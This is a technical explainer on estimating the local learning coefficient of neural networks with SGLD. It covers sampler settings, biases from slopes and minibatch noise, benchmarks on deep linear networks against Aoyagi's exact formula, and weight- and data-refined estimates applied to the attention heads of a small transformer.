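The regression transformers were trained on 153.6 million samples, so β = 1/log n would give an nβ of about 8 million, but the researchers used 30. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) points out that Watanabe's theorem also covers β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1. An nβ of 30 corresponds to a β₀ of about 0.000004. The theorem describes the limit of infinite data, so it offers little assurance about such a small β₀ at a finite n.

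A small nβ allows shorter chains. To avoid divergence, ε·nβ·μ must stay below 4, where μ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The chain takes about 1/(ε·γ) steps to spread out in a direction whose curvature is γ/(nβ). Together, these constraints mean that the chain needs at least nβ·μ/(4γ) steps. If μ is 100, that is 1.8 million steps with the nβ and γ in the table's first row, but only 150 with those in the third. The chain can be shorter because the estimate leaves out the shallow directions.

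If nβ is too small, the weights can also cross barriers into other basins. If it is too large, the sampled losses barely exceed the loss at w*, and the noise in them is larger than the difference. Cullen and colleagues suggest running the sampler at several values of nβ, plotting λ̂ against 1/log(nβ), and extending the line to zero. This relies on the approximation λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity. For a²·b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the predicted shortfall at nβ = 30 is 0.29, more than half of the true value. The approximation leaves out the pull toward w*, so the extrapolation does not recover directions that γ has suppressed.

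When γ is too small, the chain can drift to a different minimum. The loss may then fall below its starting value, or different chains may settle at different losses. When γ is too large, the pull toward the starting weights outweighs the gradient, and λ̂ no longer depends on the shape of the loss. If chains diverge or find lower losses, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 while reducing the step size and lengthening the run.

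The meaning of γ varies between papers. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses γ·‖w − w*‖² in the exponent, without the factor of ½ that Lau and colleagues include, so its γ = 1 is their γ = 2. Cai specifies a localization radius h = 1/√γ.

### Batch size

A small batch makes both the recorded losses and the gradient noisy, and the gradient noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose. If a single example's gradient has variance v for some weight, the added variance is ε·(nβ)²·v/(4B) times the injected variance, where B is the batch size. In the million-weight runs, with B = 500, this ratio is 0.13·v. With v = 1, the weights would spread too far and λ̂ would be about 13 per cent too high. For the regression transformers, with nβ = 30 and B = 1,024, the added variance would be about a thousandth of a per cent of the injected variance.

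Larger batches don't harm the estimate, but they take more computation. A user who suspects that gradient noise is inflating λ̂ can double the batch size and check whether λ̂ falls.

### Negative estimates

The LLC is always positive, but λ̂ is negative whenever the average sampled loss is below the loss at the starting weights. This can happen even when the chain starts at a true local minimum, if it moves to a lower one. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the starting weights, each of which risks exploring too little.

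The more common problem is a starting point that isn't a minimum. Take the simplest case, a loss that is a pure slope, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x, where g is the gradient. With t = nβ and h² = 1/γ, the sampler's target is proportional to

exp(−t·g·x − ‖x‖²/(2h²))

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian centred at −t·h²·g, which is downhill from the start. At that centre the loss is lower by t·h²·‖g‖². Since the loss is linear, this is also the average drop, and multiplying by t gives Cai's result:

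λ̂ = −t²h²‖g‖²

For example, with nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −100. A real loss has curvature as well as slope, so positive and negative contributions can partly cancel. A low positive λ̂ at a checkpoint taken before training finishes may therefore come from a remaining slope rather than from degeneracy.

Researchers often estimate the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, where the gradient is not zero. Cai did this for five small networks learning to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one epoch (one pass through the data). It first became positive at epoch 9, when the training loss had fallen from 2.30 to 0.24, and then rose to 373 at epoch 100. When Cai changed only the baseline, using the lowest loss along each chain, the estimate instead fell from 235 at epoch 1 to 91 at epoch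 100.

### Using the variance instead

Imai's formula, (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses, avoids this choice. Imai tested it on a mixture of two normal distributions with a true λ of 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, the estimates averaged 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.139. With 50 points per dataset, the standard deviation was almost the same. Averaging estimates over many fresh datasets reduces the standard deviation much faster than enlarging a single dataset, but it requires a source of new data.

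Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, compared Imai's formula with their own on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, where λ is again 0.75. Imai's estimates averaged 0.754 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and theirs averaged 0.758 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Their method uses the mean formula, but takes its baseline from predictions averaged over the posterior at β = 1. Both test models have only three parameters, and applying the method to a neural network would require running the sampler a second time and storing the averaged prediction for every data point.

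A slope still affects the variance formula's estimate. For the purely linear loss, the formula gives +t²h²‖g‖², equal and opposite to the mean formula's estimate. Minibatch noise increases the variance estimate further.

Cai then tested the correction for that noise on the MNIST networks, a harder case than the one-weight loss w², where it had worked. Cai ran five chains from every checkpoint, with nβ = 10,000. At each step, the program held the weights fixed and measured the noise by evaluating the loss on 512 separate batches of 64 images, which added 32,768 image evaluations. The correction is unbiased only if these batches are independent of the ones that move the weights, so the program could not save computation by reusing the gradient's batch.

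| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean formula, baseline at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Variance formula, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance formula, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| Share of uncorrected variance due to noise | 55.1% | 77.5% | 59.2% |

The uncorrected variance fell throughout, while the corrected variance fell and then rose. Cai repeated the comparison with four localization radii, from half to four times the typical size of a weight. The corrected variance fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius.

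The pattern is therefore reproducible for this one kind of network, but its cause is less clear. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss variation that came from the slope at the checkpoint, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic specific to a particular radius, not as an estimate of λ.

### Comparing estimates

Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings on one trained network, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At each of several step sizes, they found a log-linear relationship between λ̂ and γ. Cai's results show a similar sensitivity. At epoch 40, the corrected variance was 65 at the smallest radius and 840 at the largest.

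The true λ does not depend on γ, but the quadratic formula suggests why λ̂ does. Each tenfold increase in γ suppresses the directions in another tenfold range of curvature. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, λ̂ falls by the same amount each time. If shallow directions greatly outnumber steep ones, as they may in a large network, λ̂ can fall by the same factor each time.

A value of λ̂ has little meaning without its settings, and two values are comparable only if their settings were identical. Cullen and colleagues kept theirs fixed across all their runs and interpreted only relative differences. Lau and colleagues, who followed the image classifier ResNet18 through training, calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments and kept those settings throughout. A few runs still diverged or gave negative estimates, and they removed those by hand. The loss function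 must also be the same. Elliott and colleagues used one fixed loss to compare agents trained under different reward settings.

Using the same settings for two networks still doesn't guarantee that the estimates will rank them correctly. Suppose network A has 100 directions of curvature 1, network B has 300 directions of curvature 0.01, and all other directions are flat. The true values of λ are 50 for A and 150 for B. With nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, exact sampling gives 50 for A and 145 for B. With γ = 5, it gives 43 for A and 8 for B, so the more complex network looks simpler. Repeating the comparison at several values of γ would reveal the reversal.

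## How accurate is the estimate where the true value is known?

We can check the estimator only on networks whose true λ is known from another method, and few such networks exist. The general exact method is to find a resolution of singularities, the changes of variables that Hironaka's theorem guarantees exist.

### Why true values are rare

A resolution replaces the weights w with new coordinates u. In these coordinates, the rise in loss above its minimum is a positive factor times a product of even powers, u1^(2k1)·u2^(2k2)·…. The substitution also scales volume by a factor that behaves like u1^(h1)·u2^(h2)·…. Each coordinate with a nonzero k gives a ratio (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these.

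For the round bowl w1² + w2², we can set w1 = u1 and w2 = u1·u2. The loss becomes u1²·(1 + u2²), and areas scale by a factor of |u1|. So k1 = 1 and h1 = 1, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same value the area of the disc gives. This substitution misses the line w1 = 0, so a full proof needs a second substitution with the two weights swapped. Harder losses need long chains of substitutions, each of which splits the problem into more cases.

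*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists the models whose learning coefficients theorists have calculated exactly using special arguments, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, factor analysis and deep linear networks.

Deep linear networks are the closest of these to modern practice. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different sets of matrices have the same product. For example, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the output. Hitchcock and Hoogland use a result of Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, who showed that such changes can turn every solution into matrices of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The value of λ then depends only on the ranks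 of products of neighbouring layers, and finding it becomes a counting problem.

### Aoyagi's formula

The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published the general solution in 2024. Take a network with N weight matrices and layer widths H0, H1, …, HN, where H0 is the number of inputs and HN the number of outputs. Let r be the rank of the matrix that the network should learn, and call Δi = Hi − r the spare width of layer i. The formula uses a particular set of ℓ + 1 layers, which satisfies three conditions:

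- Every spare width in the set is smaller than every spare width outside it.
- The spare widths in the set add up to at least ℓ times the largest of them.
- They add up to less than ℓ times the smallest spare width outside the set.

If the set contains every layer, only the middle condition applies. Write S for the sum of the spare widths in the set and Q for the sum of their squares. Let a = S − ℓ·(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With its terms collected, the formula is

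λ = ½·[r·(H0 + HN) − r²] + [S² + a·(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − Q/4

The first term is half the number of parameters needed to specify a matrix of rank r. The other terms are the increase due to the spare width.

The smallest interesting case has two 2×2 matrices, A and B, whose target product is zero. Here r = 0, all three layers have a spare width of 2, and the set contains all three, so ℓ = 2. This gives S = 6, Q = 12 and a = 2, so λ = 36/8 − 12/4 = 3/2. A regular model with the same eight weights would have λ = 8/2 = 4. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so counting curved directions there would give λ = 0.

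We can confirm the answer by counting dimensions. If A is invertible, B must be zero, which fixes four of the eight weights and gives λ = 4/2 = 2. If A and B both have rank 1, specifying A takes three numbers. Specifying B takes two more, because its columns must lie along the one direction that A sends to zero. These solutions form a five-dimensional family in an eight-dimensional space, so three directions lead away from it and λ = 3/2. Both families pass through the origin, and the one with the lower λ dominates the low-loss volume there. All these solutions compute the same function, so a network's outputs alone do not determine its λ.

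In examples like this, adding layers increases the number of weights but lowers λ or leaves it unchanged. If the target is the zero matrix and every layer has width 100, the formula gives λ = 5,000 for one matrix, 3,750 for two and 2,750 for ten, while the number of weights grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Lau and colleagues saw the same decline when they evaluated the formula for random networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

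The formula gives the smallest λ among all the perfect solutions, but a particular solution can have a higher one. For example, with two 100×100 matrices, one invertible and the other of rank 50, the true LLC at those weights is 5,000, but the formula gives 4,687.5, about 6 per cent less. A perfect estimate of the local value would therefore look slightly too high when compared with the formula.

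### Random networks with up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of deep linear networks with random depths, widths and weights. With probability one half, they reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank, which made the solutions more degenerate. They then ran SGLD from those weights and compared λ̂ with the value given by Aoyagi's formula.

| Weights (approx.) | Layers | Widths | Data points | SGLD steps | Runs |
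|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors for each size but give no average, so the result is better evidence of general agreement than of any particular precision. Some runs failed because the chain diverged, but the paper does not separate them from runs skipped for lack of computing power, so the failure rate is unknown.

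All networks of the same size shared one set of sampler settings. The acceptance check showed that these settings suited some networks better than others, and some runs had low acceptance. Tuning the settings for each network might have reduced both the errors and the failures.

The test was also easier than one on a language model would be. The target outputs came from the network itself, without added noise, so the loss at the starting weights w* was zero on every example. The baseline loss therefore had no error, and it did not vary between examples. In a language model, that variation can hide a small excess loss.

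*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* also tested the effect of random batches in a nonlinear network, for which the true λ is unknown. The ReLU network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, small enough for MALA, the algorithm that uses the full gradient and rejects some of its steps. SGLD and MALA gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This shows that batches of 32 examples did little harm, but it does not show that either sampler found the true λ, because both used the same step size and could share an error from stopping too soon.

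### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the linear-network test into a benchmark for different samplers. In the latest version of their paper, they also removed the mismatch between the smallest λ and the local one by constructing two kinds of weights. At "special" weights, Aoyagi's formula provably gives the local value. "Generic" weights are usually less degenerate, and for these they use the ranks to compute λ separately.

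Special weights start as matrices with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, in a network whose layers all have the same width. Generic weights start with a different number of ones in each layer, and their rows and columns are shuffled. A random change of basis then hides the zeros and ones without changing λ.

The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four variants:

- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient, and gives that weight a step size of ε/(√v + c), where c is a small constant.
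- AdamSGLD does the same, and also replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients.
- SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the weights momentum, which friction gradually removes and noise restores.
- SGNHT (the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) is similar, but increases the friction when the weights move too fast and reduces it when they move too slowly.

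For the main comparison, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 problems at special weights in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Each run had 50,000 steps, and they discarded the first 90 per cent. They measured the relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, the share of runs that ended in numerical failure, and the share of network pairs that the estimates ranked correctly.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate and ordered the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for the same average error. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and doubtful at 100,000.

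The likely reason is that these two samplers adapt the step size to each weight. Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights, and the steepest direction in the network limits it. Preconditioning gives small steps to weights with large gradients and larger steps to the others. Each weight's step size also scales its noise and its pull towards w*, which keeps both in balance with the gradient step.

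Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred RMSProp to Adam because its failures are easier to notice. When RMSProp's step size is too large, the loss spikes and λ̂ jumps far above d/2, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss curves give no obvious warning, so a user who doesn't know the true λ could easily accept a wrong estimate.

The comparison between special and generic weights complicates this recommendation. That comparison used smaller networks, with two to five layers and widths of 5 to 50, and ran each sampler at its best step size.

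| Sampler | Special weights (most degenerate) | Generic weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, more scatter | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Slightly too high, more scatter | Consistently too high, less scatter |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high, more scatter | Consistently too high, less scatter |
| SGHMC | Accurate, more scatter | Accurate, less scatter |
| SGNHT | Accurate, more scatter | Accurate, less scatter |

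SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on these small networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the two adaptive samplers overestimated λ at generic weights. They also could not check whether the overestimates persist in large networks, because computing λ at generic weights requires solving a series of optimization problems whose number grows too quickly with depth and width. The evidence for RMSProp in large networks therefore comes only from the most degenerate solutions, which ordinary training may rarely reach.

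On one attention head of a four-layer transformer trained on text, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes and fewer spikes in the loss than plain SGLD. The true value is unknown here, so this comparison tests only stability.

### A nonlinear test with two weights

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give exact values for some nonlinear networks with only two adjustable weights. Their algorithm handles any polynomial loss in two variables. It plots the exponents of each term as a point, adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. In suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal meets the edge of this shape. For w1²·w2⁴, the only point is (2, 4), so the diagonal meets the edge at (4, 4) and λ = 1/4.

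Unsuitable coordinates give the wrong value of λ. For example, the loss (y − x²)² has terms in y², x²y and x⁴, which would give λ = 3/4. Replacing y with y + x² turns the loss into y², which gives the correct value of 1/2. The algorithm searches for such substitutions, and its inventors proved an upper bound on how many it needs.

They applied it to networks that multiply by the same 2×2 matrix at every layer and raise each intermediate value to a fixed power. The entries of the matrix are θ1 + θ2, θ1² (twice) and θ2², where θ1 and θ2 are the two weights. They then ran SGLD at the origin, with five chains of 10,000 steps, ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. When the power is 2, the results are:

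| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates were also too low for powers of 3 and 4, and a few of the largest cases failed numerically.

Much of the shortfall probably comes from chains that were too short. With one layer, the loss near the origin behaves like s² + t⁴, where s = θ1 + θ2 and t is the distance along the line s = 0, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4. With five layers it behaves like (s² + t⁴)³¹, which is almost flat until the weights have moved most of the way to 1. In 10,000 steps of this size, a free weight drifts only about 0.3. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used one fixed group of settings, so better tuning might well reduce the errors. But a user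 who didn't know the exact answer would have had little reason to suspect a 75 per cent error.

### The missing convergence theory

No theorem explains the estimate's accuracy on deep linear networks, because these networks violate the limits on gradient growth that existing convergence proofs assume.

For example, if the loss is w⁴ and the settings are those for million-weight networks, ε·nβ is 0.00362 and one gradient step takes w to w·(1 − 0.00724·w²). When |w| exceeds about 16.6, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so the chain diverges. Random noise could in principle carry w that far, so an endless run isn't guaranteed to remain stable. But the typical spread of w is only 0.035, and a chain of 50,000 steps has practically no chance of reaching 16.6.

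A proof for a bounded weight space would not apply to the estimator either, because the Gaussian pull leaves the space unbounded. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the central question is what determines the region that a chain explores in practice. Until someone answers it, the case for the estimator is empirical, and it is strongest for networks similar to those tested.

### From linear networks to transformers

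Transformers differ from deep linear networks in ways that matter for the estimate. In a linear network, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in other models, half that number is only an upper limit on λ. For the loss w⁴, one direction leads away from the solution, but λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Linear networks lack this extra degeneracy, so tests on them cannot show whether SGLD measures it correctly. SGLD did badly on the two-weight polynomial networks, which do have it.

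The special weights also avoid the shallow directions that cause trouble elsewhere. The inputs range from −10 to 10, and the construction keeps each layer's nonzero singular values between about 0.37 and 2.7, so every direction with nonzero curvature has a curvature of at least 9. The estimator starts to miss directions when their curvature falls to about γ/(nβ), which is 0.000014 in these tests. A transformer may have many directions near or below its own threshold.

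That threshold is also usually much higher for transformers, as the earlier comparison of published settings shows, so the successful tests do not validate the settings that researchers use for language models. They do show that short SGLD chains can recover λ in large, degenerate models, which was far from obvious. Absolute values of λ̂ for transformers remain uncalibrated.

For this reason, most users compare estimates instead of interpreting single values. Lau and colleagues did this with the image classifier ResNet18, whose true λ is unknown, changing one training setting at a time. The benchmarks give this approach some support. For the two adaptive samplers, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the order of the networks became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did. In the polynomial test, the values were badly wrong, but 42 of the 45 pairs of networks with different λ were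 still in the right order.

However, most of these pairs are easy to order. The linear networks in the 10-million class have widths from 500 to 2,000, and λ grows roughly as the square of the width, so width alone can make the true values differ by a factor of 16. Someone following one network through training may want to compare two checkpoints whose λ differs by 2 per cent, and neither benchmark measures how often the estimator would order such a pair correctly.

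## How is the estimate restricted to one component or one kind of data?

The estimates so far describe a whole network on a single dataset, so they don't show which part of the network the data constrain or which data constrain it most. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Zach Furman and Daniel Murfet introduced two restricted versions of the LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights move and keeps all the others at their trained values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen data distribution. A user can combine the two to measure, for example, how tightly computer code constrains one attention head.

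### The changes to the definition and the sampler

The component's weights are v and all the other weights are u, with trained values v* and u*. L′ is the loss on the chosen data. V(ε) is now the volume of only those settings of v near v* for which L′(u*, v) is within ε of L′(u*, v*). The refined LLC is the exponent at which this volume shrinks as ε goes to 0.

The localized tempered posterior becomes a distribution over v alone, proportional to

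exp(−nβ·L′_n(u*, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v*‖²)

where L′_n is the average loss on a sample of the chosen data.

Three steps of the SGLD algorithm change: the batches come from the chosen data, the baseline is the loss at w* on those data, and each update changes only v. The program computes the usual update, then sets every entry outside the component to zero. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) specifies that this mask covers the noise as well as the gradient. If it covered only the gradient, the noise would still move the weights outside the component at random, and that movement would itself raise the loss.

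A restricted run still needs the loss of the whole network at every step, so it takes not much less computation than an unrestricted one. When the batch of text is fixed, though, the layers before the component give the same output every time. Ji and colleagues computed that output once and stored it.

### What changing the data does to the estimate

Elliott and colleagues point out that the estimator makes sense near any local minimum of the loss it uses, even if training used a different loss. Weights trained on a mixture of texts, however, are usually not at a minimum for code alone. Suppose that in one direction the loss on code is ½·(v − b)², while training left v at 0. Ji and colleagues derive this direction's contribution:

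λ̂ = nβ/(2·(nβ + γ)) − (nβ)²·b²·(nβ + 2γ)/(2·(nβ + γ)²)

With Wang and colleagues' settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the contribution is 0.065 when b = 0 and negative when b is above about 0.13. A low estimate on new data can therefore mean that those data hardly constrain the component, or that the component doesn't fit them well.

Ji and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed network's predictions from the trained network's predictions. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is a minimum on any data. The estimate then measures how tightly the data constrain the weights to preserve the network's current behaviour, correct or not.

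Even then, different estimates on two datasets need not mean different true values. Ji and colleagues prove that two distributions give the same λ if the ratio between their probabilities stays between two positive constants. For example, suppose a fraction p of the data constrain one weight and the rest constrain another, so that the loss is

50·(p·v1² + (1 − p)·v2²)

The true λ is 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. With the same settings, exact sampling gives an estimate of 0.88 at p = 0.5 but 0.53 at p = 0.01. Unlike the true λ, the estimate changes with how often the data depend on each weight. Someone studying specialization may well prefer an estimate with this sensitivity, but the sensitivity is a property of the estimate at those settings.

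The scale of the loss matters for the same reason. If only a third of the tokens in a text count towards the loss, averaging over all the tokens has the same effect as dividing nβ by three.

### Why the components do not add up to the whole

The values for the components don't necessarily add up to the value for the network. Ji and colleagues show this with the loss K(u, v) = (u + v)², where each component is a single weight with a trained value of 0. If one weight is fixed at 0, the loss is the square of the other, so λ = 1/2 for each component. When both weights move, the region where K is below ε is the strip where |u + v| is less than √ε. Its area within a fixed disc is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ for the network is also 1/2, although the component values sum to 1. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so a change in v can cancel a change in u, but not while v is frozen.

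The table compares this loss with three others, two of them also from Ji and colleagues.

| Loss | λ, only u moves | λ, only v moves | Sum | λ, both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (v + u²)² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| u²·v² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row comes from a network with output a + b − ab and trained values a = b = 1. The variables u and v are the distances from those values. If either weight equals 1, the output is 1 whatever the other weight is. Each weight therefore looks unnecessary when varied alone, but the output changes if both move. Two components that back each other up can behave like this, and estimating each one separately would miss both.

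In the third row, freezing v leaves the loss u⁴, which has no curvature at zero, although the full loss is curved there. Counting a component's curved directions can therefore give the wrong value even when the same method works for the whole model.

For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues prove that the joint estimate for several components is never larger than the sum of their separate estimates, and that the two are equal only when the components don't interact. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, the joint estimate for the eight attention heads of the first layer was 5.8 per cent below the sum.

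### A transformer with sixteen heads

Wang and colleagues tried both refinements on a language model small enough to study head by head. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and its other two weight matrices determine what it copies. The model had two layers of eight heads each and, unlike a normal transformer, no MLP blocks. It had about three million weights, including about 33,000 in each head. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, a public collection of text, with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and up to 1,024 tokens of context.

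Each estimate used four chains of 200 steps, with no burn-in. Omitting the burn-in does little harm here, because the pull towards w* is so strong that a weight with no effect on the loss reaches its full spread, about 0.07, within a few dozen steps. Including the early steps in the average lowers the contribution of a shallow direction by only about 3 per cent.

The absolute values are harder to defend. With γ/(nβ) at 6.7, directions of low curvature add little to the estimate. According to the quadratic theory, a chain with Wang and colleagues' step size of 10⁻³ diverges in any direction with a curvature above about 127. The largest curvature of the whole model reached about 5,000 during training, though the curvatures within one head may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues have some confidence in the order of the heads but do not guarantee the values.

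To check the estimates they needed to know what each head did. They replaced one head's output with its average over the dataset, which is called mean ablation, and found the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most. A program sorted these tokens by the kind of pattern they completed, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. They arrived at four types of head:

- Two previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.
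- One current-token head attends almost entirely to the current token.
- Two induction heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again.
- Eleven multigram heads predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent … from".

### Curves over training

The weight-refined estimates of the heads started out similar and then diverged. Wang and colleagues used K-means clustering to group the heads by the shape of their estimate curves. They compared K-means with three other clustering methods and used curves measured on both code and the Pile.

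In the second layer, every method separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, with two clusters, one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three clusters, the methods disagreed about which head to split off. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the standard scores for judging clusters did not work well with only eight curves per layer. Their claim that the clusters match the types of head is therefore better supported in the second layer than in the first.

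In the second layer, the heads with low values at the end of training were those whose behavior a short rule can describe, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. Among the multigram heads, those with more distinct multigrams tended to have higher final values. Both results fit the interpretation of λ as the amount of information needed to specify the weights, since a list of phrases takes more bits than a rule.

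The count of multigrams covers only the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most when the head was ablated, so it measures the variety of the head's main uses rather than everything it memorized. It also depends on a list of patterns that the researchers compiled by hand. The correlation is based on only eleven heads from one network.

### Separating the induction heads with code

Wang and colleagues then measured the same heads on code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected the induction heads to have higher values there. They expected lower values for the multigram heads, whose phrases are rare in code. Both predictions were correct.

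The two induction heads had nearly the same estimated coefficient on the Pile at the end of training. On code, head 1:6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero) had a clearly higher one than head 1:7. This suggested that 1:6 had specialized in the kind of repetition found in code. Ablation supported this idea, because the predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1:7.

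The curves on code also suggested that the heads formed at different times, with 1:6 peaking several thousand steps after 1:7. To test this, the researchers compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, a gap that grows as a model learns to use earlier text. They tracked this gap with one induction head ablated at a time, which isolates the other head's contribution, and found the same order.

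The multigram heads' lower estimates on code are more ambiguous. These heads may hold less information about code, as Wang and colleagues predicted, but a slope in the loss on code would also lower the estimates.

Changing the data made less difference for the model as a whole. The curves for children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Only the curves for programming languages had a different shape.

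### The multigram circuit

The most unusual use of data refinement led to the discovery of a circuit, a group of heads that work together. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but cannot combine heads from different layers. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target, so the loss measured how closely the two-layer model's predictions matched them. They used each head's resulting estimate to measure how much information the head held about simple multigrams.

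Early in training, these estimates followed the ordinary weight-refined ones. At around 8,000 steps, they began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer but kept rising for those in the second. Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer, which used it to predict more complicated multigrams.

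The falling estimates alone would not establish this. As the two-layer model gets better than the one-layer model, its weights move away from those that best imitate the one-layer model. The loss then has a slope at w*, which lowers the estimate even if no head has forgotten anything. The evidence for the circuit comes from three other tests.

The ablations were repeated at 8,500 steps and at the end of training. Head 0:7 at first completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but by the end it mainly helped close brackets and quotation marks. Processing of the phrase "years ago" moved from a head in the first layer to one in the second.

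They also wrote sentences with brackets and measured how well the model closed them. Ablating head 1:5 in the second layer raised the loss sharply. They then used path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, to remove the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to head 1:5. By the end of training, this made the model worse at predicting nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones.

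Finally, they compared the weight matrices directly using composition scores, which measure how strongly a later head reads from the directions an earlier head writes to. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell early in training, then rose together while the induction heads were forming.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland described the refined LLC as one tool among several. He said the estimates suggested that information was moving between layers, and that ablations and composition scores confirmed it. He also said the team still did not fully understand the model.

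### Would curvature or ablation have done as well?

Wang and colleagues compared their results with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures, which they also computed for single heads. The trace needs less tuning than SGLD and takes about as much compute. It separated some types of head and detected some of the stages of training. But its curves were noisier, and in the second layer one could as easily have grouped the induction head 1:6 with the multigram heads. On code, the trace was too noisy to interpret.

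They regard the partial agreement as meaningful because one method uses second derivatives at a single point, while the other uses gradients at many nearby points. However, some agreement was likely anyway, because such a strong pull towards w* makes the estimate partly a measure of curvature.

Two other curvature measures did worse, though the researchers tried them only on the whole model. The trace of the Fisher information looked like a noisier version of the Hessian trace. Measuring the rank of the Hessian required a threshold below which a curvature counted as zero. Two ways of choosing the threshold gave different curves, and neither showed the known stages clearly. The researchers call the rank result inconclusive because their method may not have measured the rank accurately.

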